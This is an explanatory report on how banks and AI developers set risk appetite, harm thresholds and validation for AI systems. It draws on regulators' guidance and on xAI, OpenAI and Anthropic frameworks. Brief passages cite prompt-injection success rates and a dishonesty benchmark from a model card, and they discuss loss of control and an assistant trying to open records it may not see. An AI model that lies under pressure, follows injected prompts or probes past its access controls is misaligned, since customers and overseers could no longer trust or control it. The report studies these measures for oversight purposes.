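ASIC's records of two companies show that breaches of risk appetite can last for years. At one company, two of three non-financial risks were outside appetite for all 24 months that ASIC examined, and the third was close to it, while all three financial risks stayed within appetite. At the other, one non-financial risk was outside appetite for 30 consecutive months. ASIC suggested that the boards had tacitly accepted this. It kept the companies anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether either had promised zero breaches.

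A zero limit on harmful output would be even harder to keep, because a language model that talks to enough people will eventually produce some. If each of the assistant's expected 2 million conversations a year has the same chance *p* of ending in harm, the chance of a year without any harm is (1 − *p*)^2,000,000. For that chance to reach 95%, the assistant would have to fail less than once in 39 million conversations. Even if it failed only once in a million, there would be an 86% chance of at least one harmful conversation in the first year. A single one would turn the indicator red, and the bank would have to withdraw the assistant or keep using it despite breaching the limit. If the bank keeps using it, the indicator will stay red even in good months, and directors will learn to ignore it.

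A zero limit also rewards weak testing. Suppose the assistant fails in 0.3% of hostile conversations. A team that tests 1,000 such conversations has a 5% chance of finding no failures, while a team that tests 100 has a 74% chance. A manager who wants to launch therefore has a reason to ask for the smaller test or a narrower definition of harm.

Boards still have understandable reasons for stating a zero risk appetite. A bank can hardly announce that it accepts a few breaches of privacy law a year, and staff may treat any number above zero as an allowance. ASIC agrees that an aspirational statement sends staff a message, but warns that the effect is much weaker if nobody faces consequences for a breach. It liked statements that also described what the company expected after a breach, such as how staff should report and fix it. A board can do the same for AI by stating that it wants no privacy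 breaches and setting the level at which someone must act.

Zero appetite also works for things that people control directly. A bank can insist that nobody launches an untested version or conceals a failure, and can discipline anyone who does. It must then check for both. One Australian company had no appetite for "deliberate, material or notable systemic breaches", but it measured only whether breaches were material, so its directors had no measure of whether anyone had broken a rule on purpose.

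### A poor clause and a usable one

A board in a hurry might adopt something like this:

> The bank has zero tolerance for harm from AI. It uses AI responsibly, follows industry best practice and keeps AI risk low at all times.

Any director would vote for this clause, but it is too vague for managers to base decisions on. With three harmful conversations in 1,000, the assistant violates the first sentence, yet its managers could argue that it satisfies the second. The clause leaves "responsibly" and "low" open to whatever interpretation the reader prefers. The Financial Stability Board advises against ambiguous or subjective limits and against basing limits strictly on what other companies do, which is roughly what "industry best practice" means.

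A usable clause is longer and duller:

> The bank uses an AI assistant so customers can get answers at any hour. The bank accepts that some answers will be incomplete or wrong, provided that customers can easily reach a member of staff. The assistant may not move money and may read only the records of the customer it is talking to. Every new version must go through at least 1,000 hostile test conversations. The executive committee may launch a version if no more than 0.5% of those conversations end in harmful output. At 0.4% or above, the head of digital banking must first explain each failure to the chief risk officer. Above 0.5%, only the board's risk committee may approve the launch. Whatever the score, the head of digital banking must tell the chief risk officer within one working day if the assistant discloses one customer's details to another. The risk committee will review these limits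 every year, and sooner if the bank changes the underlying model's supplier or expects more than 3 million conversations a year.

The opening gives the reason for taking the risk, which both the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee ask for. Directors need this reason to judge whether the benefit still justifies the failures. The opening also distinguishes mistakes the bank can tolerate from those it can't.

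The bank has a good chance of keeping its zero limit on moving money, because it can withhold the necessary permissions instead of relying on the model's behavior. The restriction on customer records works the same way, but an engineer could set the permissions wrongly or an impostor could get past the security questions, so the clause still requires a report of any disclosure. If one of the assistant's three failures in testing revealed a customer's full account history, the 0.3% score would still be green, but the chief risk officer would hear about it within a day.

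That reporting rule also covers harm that costs the bank very little. If the assistant gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, the bank may pay little or nothing, so a risk appetite stated in operational losses would barely reflect the harm.

The review rule is needed because a percentage doesn't reflect growth in use. If the assistant's failure rate stays the same while conversations rise from 2 million to 3 million, 50% more people are harmed but the score doesn't change. The Basel Committee lists large increases in business volume among the factors a board should consider when it reviews its limits.

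The clause has weaknesses too. In a test of 1,000 conversations, three failures would be green, four or five would be amber, and six would need the risk committee, so chance could easily decide which rule applies. The clause also doesn't justify the 0.5% figure. All its percentages apply before launch, so the bank also needs a key risk indicator to warn of trouble once the assistant is in use. It could count the assistant's attempts to open records it has no permission to see. Each blocked attempt is harmless, but a rise would show that the bank was relying more heavily on its access controls. By contrast, most of the compliance measures ASIC saw counted breaches that had already happened.

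A company that develops frontier models could borrow the form of this clause but would struggle to set its risk appetite the way a bank does. A bank bases its appetite largely on what it can afford to lose. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, nearly all the harm would fall on people outside the company, so the company couldn't use the size of its reserves to judge how much of that risk is acceptable.

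### Whether AI needs its own appetite

A bank with a good clause still has to decide whether to put it in a separate appetite statement for AI or cover AI within the risks it already manages. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, addressed this question in a framework for its examiners. It announced the framework in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026).

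The title is misleading for readers who know "superintelligence" from AI research, where it usually means a system far more capable than any human. The OCC, citing a recent executive order, uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, including customer-service chatbots, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

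The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and says banks "are not required to define a separate SI risk appetite". A bank should manage whatever AI adds to its operational, compliance, credit and other risks. The OCC also suggests classifying a system by the damage it could do rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

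Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says in its summary of the framework's governance component that the board and senior management "may establish an SI risk appetite". This wording is compatible with "not required". A bank is free to write a separate appetite, and an examiner should not criticise it for lacking one.

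The framework doesn't bind banks, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. However, the OCC's guidelines for large banks (2023) do list a general risk appetite statement, along with limits for front-line units and processes for dealing with breaches.

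A board has good reasons to use the existing categories. A wrong answer that loses a customer £500 does the same harm whether it came from the bank's AI assistant or its call centre, and the bank should want to know which makes that mistake more often. Separate statements for AI make that comparison harder. They can also lead to double counting, since an address leaked by the assistant is both a privacy breach and an AI failure. And they can lead to arguments about which systems count as AI, because a manager who dislikes the AI limits might describe a product as ordinary automation.

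The main argument for a separate AI risk appetite is that AI can fail in several businesses at once. Suppose the customer assistant, the fraud detector and the loan-application system all depend on one developer's model. Each may be within its own limit, yet a faulty update could disrupt all three. The Financial Stability Board tells banks to consider how risks in different businesses might compound one another, and to set limits on large concentrations. If AI appears only as a line in each business's statement, nobody may be responsible for the concentration.

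A risk that is left to be covered elsewhere may also end up not being covered at all. One of the companies ASIC reviewed left compliance risk out of its group statement as "not applicable" and relied on its subsidiaries' statements. Its board therefore had no approved measures of compliance risk across the group and received whatever information management considered relevant. A bank that spreads its AI limits across five risk categories could easily leave its directors without approved measures of its overall AI risk.

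Most banks would probably do best to add a short AI section to their existing statement. Financial losses and privacy breaches would stay under the limits that already cover them, so that the bank counts each one once and holds people and software to the same standard. The AI section would contain only what the other categories don't cover: the tasks that the bank will not give to AI, the tests that a system must pass before launch, and a limit on dependence on any one developer. For example, the board might allow no more than two critical services to rely on the same developer's model unless the bank has tested a replacement.

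## Where the thresholds come from

The sample clause for the bank's assistant sets a limit of 0.5% and includes no reason for choosing that figure over 0.2% or 2%. A limit is one kind of threshold, which is a value or condition, set in advance, that requires a stated action once it is reached. People who set thresholds often leave out their reasons. Regulators derived some thresholds from accident records. Others began as legal rules of thumb, comparisons with rival products, or figures a company chose for itself. Directors who know where a number came from can judge what harm it represents, who agreed to accept that harm, and whether the number means anything for an AI system.

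### Accident rates in aviation and nuclear power

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing its flight and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues cite this figure in their survey of other industries. It is derived from the accident rate in the 1970s, which Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* puts at about four per million flight-hours worldwide. If faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of those accidents, that made four per ten million hours. To improve on this record, the target for all systems together was set at less than one per ten million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft has perhaps 100 different failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and dividing the target equally among them leaves one per billion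 hours for each.

The aviation training firm Sassofia (2024) gives a different account, which starts from one serious accident per million hours. A tenth of that existing rate is one per ten million, and the target only requires new designs to be no worse than old ones. The accident rates in the two accounts differ by a factor of four, yet both lead to the same one-in-a-billion threshold. This suggests that the threshold is less a measurement than a round number chosen to express a policy that flying should not become more dangerous.

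The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes its aim in much the same way. The FAA's current guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, explains that the agency began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982 because designers were adding more and more safety-critical systems, and it wanted to make sure this didn't make a catastrophic accident more likely. It intended the numbers to supplement engineers' judgement rather than replace it. Regardless of probability, designers must also assume that any single component can fail, and ensure that no single failure would be catastrophic.

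Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers measure how often the parts fail and combine the results. If a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails equally often, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in ten billion. This calculation only works if the failures are independent. Two copies of a language model don't fail independently, because a prompt that gets past one will usually get past the other. People also attack AI models on purpose, whereas the FAA's definition of the external events that designers must consider, such as gusts and bird strikes, excludes sabotage. The billion-hour figure therefore offers little help with a chatbot, though it carries over easily to new aircraft, and European regulators plan to use it for electric air taxis over cities.

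British nuclear regulation sets two thresholds for the annual risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which typically means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

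These lines date back to the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that Britain's safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The Health and Safety Executive (1988) did so and revised them in 1992, after reviewing the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving.

Even these numbers allow some flexibility. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles* describes an earlier revision of the inspectors' guidance that renamed the upper line from a "limit" to a "level", which an operator could exceed with an extremely robust ALARP case. In its 2026 consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation asks inspectors to seek an overall balance of safety instead of applying each principle rigidly. The ALARP requirement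 is firmer because it expresses a duty in a 1974 Act of Parliament.

American regulators calculate the individual risk from a nuclear plant for people within a mile of it, but an AI developer's products can harm people anywhere. If everyone on Earth faced a "broadly acceptable" risk of one in a million a year, about 8,000 people would die annually. Regulators set separate thresholds for accidents that kill many people at once, but these vary widely. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They also found that most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, so a threshold that appears in many rulebooks may have only one original justification.

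The ALARP principle transfers to AI better than the numbers do. Suppose an extra check costing £20,000 a year would cut the bank assistant's harmful-output rate from 0.3% to 0.2%. The assistant already meets the 0.5% limit, so the limit alone gives the bank no reason to buy the check. Under ALARP, the bank would have to buy it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the harm the check prevented. The principle therefore gives managers a reason to improve a system that has already passed, though critics call it vague and say it can stifle innovation.

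### The four-fifths rule in hiring

American employers have long used a threshold that started as a legal convention. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines, a hiring procedure generally shows evidence of adverse impact if it selects one racial, ethnic or sex group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.78, which is below the threshold, but hiring 40 women would meet it.

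The 0.8 figure goes back to a panel that California's fair employment agency convened in the early 1970s, and nobody calculated it as the point where unequal access to jobs becomes harmful. Dan Biddle, a specialist in employment testing, describes it in *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. The guidelines treat it as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if only a few people applied. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 hasn't necessarily broken the law, since it can still try to show that the procedure is related to the job.

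New York City brought the same ratio into AI auditing with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in 2023. Employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor calculate the ratios every year, and must publish them. The city set no pass mark and doesn't require an employer to do anything about a poor result. Vendors often cite 0.8 as a pass mark anyway, treating a figure meant to alert investigators as proof that a tool is fair.

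Outside hiring, the four-fifths rule can hide serious differences. Suppose the bank's assistant gives harmful output in 0.3% of test conversations in English and 1.5% of those in Polish. Polish speakers get harmful output five times as often, but the harmless shares are 98.5% and 99.7%, and their ratio is 0.99, far above four-fifths. A ratio of success rates works reasonably well for an outcome like getting a job, which many applicants achieve and many don't, but it barely changes when a rare harm becomes several times more common.

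### Grades that depend on other models

On the AILuminate benchmark, every grade except "Excellent" depends on how a model compares with MLCommons' reference system. "Good" models do about as well as the reference. "Very Good" models give fewer than half as many violating responses as the reference, "Fair" models give one and a half to three times as many, and "Poor" models give more than three times as many.

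If the reference system gives violating responses to 2% of the prompts, a model that also fails on 2% is graded "Good". If MLCommons later adopted a better reference that failed on only 0.6%, the same model would have more than three times as many violations as the reference and would be graded "Poor". The grade therefore doesn't represent a fixed amount of harm. The industry consortium agreed on a way to rank products without having to decide how many violating responses society should accept.

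These grades still help a company choose between suppliers. A bank can reasonably prefer a product graded "Very Good" to one graded "Fair", but it can't tell from either grade whether the better product is good enough to talk to customers. The threshold for "Excellent" is fixed at 0.1%, which allows at most 11 failures on 12,000 prompts and doesn't change when competing products improve. That threshold is demanding, but it is a round number rather than an estimate of how much harm is tolerable.

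### Numbers a company chooses for itself

xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, published a *Risk Management Framework* in August with two numerical limits on deployment. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that it built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. The December version, also from xAI (2025), kept both limits and gave no reason for either figure in the passages that set them.

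The one-in-20 limit concerns a recognisable harm, help with biological or chemical weapons, but it is little guide to how much help a model would give. If a model answered such questions at random 5% of the time, someone who asked 20 of them would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. That answer might be something found in any textbook or the step the person was missing.

The limit on dishonesty is even harder to connect to harm. xAI presented it as a criterion for the risk of losing control of AI, but AI Lab Watch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, with disastrous results. The version on the forum LessWrong called both limits near-meaningless. It also criticised xAI's safety report on Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. In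 that report, xAI played down the MASK results because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant, but the framework had no exception for programming models.

A company that picks its own tests can also leave out the ones its models do badly on. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reports that the model almost never complied with harmful requests in chat, with a violation rate of at most 0.02 under attack. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for AI agents, the rate was 0.30, and prompt injection succeeded 33% of the time. The framework then in force set no limit for AgentHarm or prompt injection, though xAI had said it planned to add more thresholds.

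xAI instead removed both numerical thresholds in the new framework it issued on 30 June (xAI, 2026). The company now commits to reviewing "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, which it does not define, and to making an overall judgement on all the evidence. Several sentences in this part of the framework match OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, almost word for word. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July.

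The old limits were badly chosen, but an outsider with the test results could check whether the company had kept to them. It is hard to see what result would breach the new wording.

### What the system already achieves

The easiest way to set a limit is to base it on the score a system already has. Managers at the bank might have seen that the assistant failed in 0.3% of hostile conversations and proposed a limit of 0.5% to leave some room. Such a limit is achievable and easy to explain. But it is based on the assistant's current performance rather than on how much harm the bank is prepared to accept, and the people who agreed to it already knew the assistant would pass.

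Comparing each version only with the one before also lets small declines add up. If the bank lets every new version be up to 5% worse than its predecessor, the failure rate could rise by 63% over ten versions without breaching the limit. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI compares the help a model would give a novice making a known biological or chemical weapon with the help available from the tools of 2021, so a new model can't look harmless just because a slightly less capable one came out last year. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its weapons thresholds, and for its threshold on automated AI research it compares the pace of progress with earlier rates.

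Old baselines become harder to use as people get used to newer tools, but recent ones carry a different risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that if developers include their competitors' models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Every company could then truthfully report that it had added little risk, while the total kept growing.

The aviation threshold was also based on past performance, but regulators used the whole industry's record and, according to Vertical, required an improvement on it. A bank could similarly find out how often its call-centre staff disclose the wrong customer's details and require the assistant to do so less often. That limit would at least be based on a harm that customers already face and for which the bank is already accountable.

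### Expert judgement about capabilities

For catastrophic risks, AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published policies and puts capability thresholds first among the elements those policies share.

OpenAI's framework has three tiers for most risks. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice with basic technical training. A model can reach the second tier for cyberattacks by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Experts wrote these descriptions by thinking through how an attack would proceed and where attackers now get stuck.

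OpenAI first runs automated tests, having chosen in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a tier. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score doesn't establish it. Specialists then try to get dangerous help from the model, outside organisations may also test it, and the company makes what it calls a holistic judgement. The earlier steps use numbers, but the final judgement depends on words such as "meaningful", and two competent biologists could disagree about whether they apply.

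Law partly defines the harm behind these tiers. California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI uses almost the same figures. The law doesn't specify how probable the incident must be, so companies decide that part of the threshold.

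Capability thresholds were designed for AI, so unlike aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, they don't have to be adapted from another field. But few people outside the companies agreed to them, and the companies seldom explain how much risk a model may pose just below a threshold.

### Using risk to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues tried to fix that weakness by proposing risk thresholds, which set limits directly on the likelihood and severity of harm. They consider these better founded than capability thresholds because capability is only one cause of harm. For example, the danger from a model that could help with a cyberattack also depends on how many criminals can get access to it.

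Risk thresholds also let a company compare dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Without such a threshold, it might demand costly safeguards against biological weapons while unknowingly accepting far more risk from hacking. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for executives to decide, after seeing a high risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers understand little about why AI models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about who might want to attack and what is vulnerable.

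A second objection is that AI, like electricity, is a general technology whose makers can't foresee or answer for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts have long faced this problem, and that regulators can specify which effects count. They would focus on single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream company could be held responsible.

The third objection is that if an estimate below the threshold allows a launch, a company has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes one easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, that companies bring in outside assessors, and that each assessor estimate only one stage of an attack. For a biological attack, one assessor would judge how much a model helps with planning, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and others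 would cover production, formulation and release.

Splitting the work among assessors would make the combined estimate harder to steer, but the company may still choose the assessors, and small biases multiply. If five assessors each estimate their stage at half its true probability, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true value.

Setting a threshold also requires a value judgment about how much risk to human life a scientific benefit can justify. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make this judgment, without admitting it, every time they release a model. That seems right, and it is a reason to make the judgment openly, but it doesn't show that companies are entitled to make it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds.

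Their solution is to use the two kinds of threshold together. Suppose a developer decides that a model may not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm. Its experts think 20 groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack and that safeguards would stop nine in ten, leaving two that would get real help. To stay within the limit, the model must not raise each group's chance of success by more than about half a percentage point. Finally, the experts judge what capability would provide that much help, which might be breaking into a realistic practice network on its own in 30% of attempts.

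That 30% becomes the capability threshold. The testing team can measure it, and directors can trace it back to a harm. They can also see how much it depends on the estimated number of groups that would try. If that number were 200 instead of 20, the largest acceptable rise in each group's chance of success would be only 0.05 percentage points, and the threshold would have to be much stricter.

Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to base the decision on either threshold alone, because risk estimates are too unreliable and a capability threshold may rest on a mistaken risk model or go out of date. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to prompt scrutiny. If a model's estimated risk crosses the threshold, managers could be required to run more tests or notify the board, which might also have the power to veto the release.

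Even a well-founded threshold limits only the risks it covers, and the risk allowed under separate thresholds adds up. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same as the earlier total of 90. An AI company that divides its risks into ten categories and gives each a reasonable-looking threshold may accept much more risk overall than it meant to.

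The bank can justify its 0.5% the way the developer does. Suppose its directors could accept 10 harmful conversations a year with people who attack the assistant. If one in 1,000 of the 2 million conversations is an attack, there will be 2,000 attacks, and a failure rate of 0.5% produces 10 harmful conversations. But if one in 100 is an attack, the same rate produces 100, so the limit should be 0.05%. The bank can't know before launch what share of conversations will be attacks, and real attackers may be better or worse than its testers. It can at least write its assumption next to the limit, so that someone can correct both later.

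Schuett, who co-wrote the 2024 argument, also worked on a more ambitious proposal, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025). *Risk Tiers* reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It proposes sorting AI systems by estimated harm wherever the estimates are good enough. In its illustration, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while 95% and 5% might not. Nearly reversing the order proposed in 2024, it would use detailed scenarios where the estimates are not good enough, and capabilities alone only where scenarios don't work either.

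Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is ready for numerical risk estimates, because organisations already report attacks and small incidents will probably come before large ones. They are less hopeful about loss of control, where the possible outcomes vary so widely that severity is hard to estimate. They say that who should choose the acceptable level of risk is a political question, which governments have so far left to the companies.

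AI companies have mostly not defined how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established risk management, including practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

European rules put some pressure on companies to do better. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs must write down how it will decide whether each serious risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

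For the main risks, the developer must define tiers by what a model can do, and it may add risk estimates or other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also estimate when a model will reach that tier. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has added safeguards and assessed the risk again. It might have to restrict or withdraw the model.

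The Code also requires a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. Suppose a tier begins where a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and earlier models gained up to eight percentage points after release because users found better ways to prompt them. To allow for similar gains, a developer would treat a score of 52% as reaching the tier. The margin must also allow for weaknesses in the tests and for safeguards that people get around. OpenAI builds in a margin without using a number by treating some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had.

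The Code lets developers choose the acceptable level but requires them to do so in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this requirement critical because it prevents developers from adjusting their tolerance when a launch approaches. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) also welcomes it. A developer could still choose a very lenient level, but it would have to justify that choice to the EU's AI Office in a report on each model, including the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

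xAI's old limits would have made an awkward fit with these rules. One measured how often a model refused and the other how often it lied, and neither described what the model could do. The June framework borrows much of the Code's terminology, which may explain why the numbers disappeared, though xAI doesn't give a reason. The Code asks for measurable tiers, so it was hardly a reason to publish none.

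### Why Anthropic leaves the tests open

Anthropic's July 2026 policy specifies which capabilities matter but not which tests will detect them. A model passes one threshold, for example, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The company says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic calls for developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe, and doesn't set a required score. It doesn't promise to follow these recommendations if its competitors don't.

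Anthropic's recent tests support the first part of this explanation. Mythos 5.1 was almost too capable for the influence-campaign test to be useful, and the company plans to drop the DNA-screening test. If the policy had named either test as decisive a year earlier, Anthropic would have had to rely on a measure it no longer trusted or amend the policy just as the result came in.

But the arrangement weakens one of the main protections a threshold offers. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to commit in advance because any company is tempted to find its own results acceptable. If a company fixes the capability but not the test, it is tempted instead to choose a test that will give an acceptable result. Anthropic concedes the related problem that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are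 adequate. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, urges Anthropic in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

That would be difficult to do well for a policy meant to last several years, as xAI's numbers show, but it is much easier for a single model. Shortly before testing begins, a developer could write down which tests will count, what results would mean the model has crossed a threshold, and what it will do if the results are inconclusive. Medical researchers similarly register the main outcome of a trial before they start. The tests would then be only weeks old, and the board could ask to see the dated document alongside the scores.

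## Checking the test before trusting its score

A developer that registers its tests in advance can't later switch to one that makes its model look safer, but it may have registered a bad test. Banks have long faced a similar problem with the mathematical models they use to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold. A faulty model can lose a bank a lot of money before anyone notices, so American supervisors have pressed banks to let people who didn't build a model look for its faults. Companies can check a safety test in much the same way.

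### SR 11-7 and effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on model risk. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted it in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* differs from the original only in technical details. In the guidance, "model" means any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula for how likely a borrower is to default.

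Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The bank's safety test would be wrong if the grader (the person or AI model that marks the conversations) missed a leaked address. It would be misused if the bank tested the assistant on questions about cards and then relied on the score to launch a version that gives mortgage advice.

The safety test fits the 2011 definition of a model quite well. Its input is 1,000 conversations, its processing is marking them and calculating a percentage, and its report is the line in the risk committee's papers. The FDIC counts a method as a model even if its inputs are matters of judgement, as long as its output is a number. It wants validators to examine all three components and to check that reports are complete and indicate the model's limitations. A validator would have to send back a report that read "0.3% against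 a limit of 0.5%, green" because it doesn't mention the test's limitations.

The guidance relies on "effective challenge", which is critical review by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. The FDIC says this takes incentives, competence and influence. Suppose the bank's best tester reports to the head of digital banking, who wants to launch in June. The tester is competent but has little incentive to find fault. An outside consultant might have a better incentive but no influence over the launch date. Outside reviewers of AI developers, such as METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments, also have only as much influence as the company gives them.

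The FDIC warns that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that suits them. If the assistant scored 0.7%, its managers would probably look through the failures for marking errors, but few would check 997 passes for anything the grader had missed. Validators should therefore check some of the passes too.

Validation has three parts. Validators judge whether the model's design suits its purpose (conceptual soundness), compare its output with what later happens (outcomes analysis), and keep checking the model as conditions change (ongoing monitoring).

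### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but is much less demanding for banks.

The 2011 text made the board ultimately responsible for how a bank managed its models. Managers were to report regularly to directors on significant model risk, and directors were to make sure this risk was within their tolerance. The board or its delegates were to approve the bank's policies and review them every year. The new text has no passage on directors' duties and recommends only clear roles and accountability.

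The agencies also put less weight on independence. In 2011 they wanted validators who had no part in developing or using the model and no stake in the result, and they suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. In 2026 they wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), calls this a notable shift. The change is partly one of emphasis, since the agencies already let developers do some of the validation in 2011 if an independent person reviewed it, and they still want challengers to have "sufficient independence". But it is harder for an outsider to judge whether a review was rigorous than to check on an organisation chart whether the tester works for the person who wants to launch.

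Under the 2011 text, internal auditors had many tasks, including checking the bank's list of models for omissions and judging whether validators had the right incentives to report problems. The 2026 text reduces these to evaluating whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether it follows its own policies. This applies only where internal audit is part of the bank's arrangements for model risk.

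The old guidance was never law, but banks spent heavily on complying with it, and Orrick reports complaints that examiners were enforcing it more strictly than intended. Under the new guidance, supervisors won't criticize a bank just for not complying, but they can still act if the bank manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC had previously set its threshold at $1 billion.

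The 2011 text defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation. The 2026 definition covers only adverse *financial* consequences. This matters for safety scores because a leaked address that costs the bank nothing hardly counts as model risk under the new definition, however much it harms the customer.

The new guidance doesn't apply to the assistant anyway. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank must use its own risk management to decide what controls these systems need. The guidance probably doesn't cover the safety test either. Its new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, which would include dividing three failures by 1,000. If an AI model marks the conversations, that more complicated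 part of the test is also excluded because it is generative AI.

When the agencies published the guidance, they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In testimony to Congress that June, the OCC (2026) said the agencies had revised the guidance to avoid impeding banks' use of AI and were still planning to ask the public what more would help. The request seems not to have appeared by early December, as it is in neither the OCC's *2026 Bulletins*, which runs to 2 December, nor its *2026 News Releases*, which runs to 4 December.

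Supervisors are still asking about AI. The OCC's November framework for examiners suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions that examiners may use. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that three top American regulators are questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank that took the footnote as permission to skip validation could therefore have to explain that decision to its examiners.

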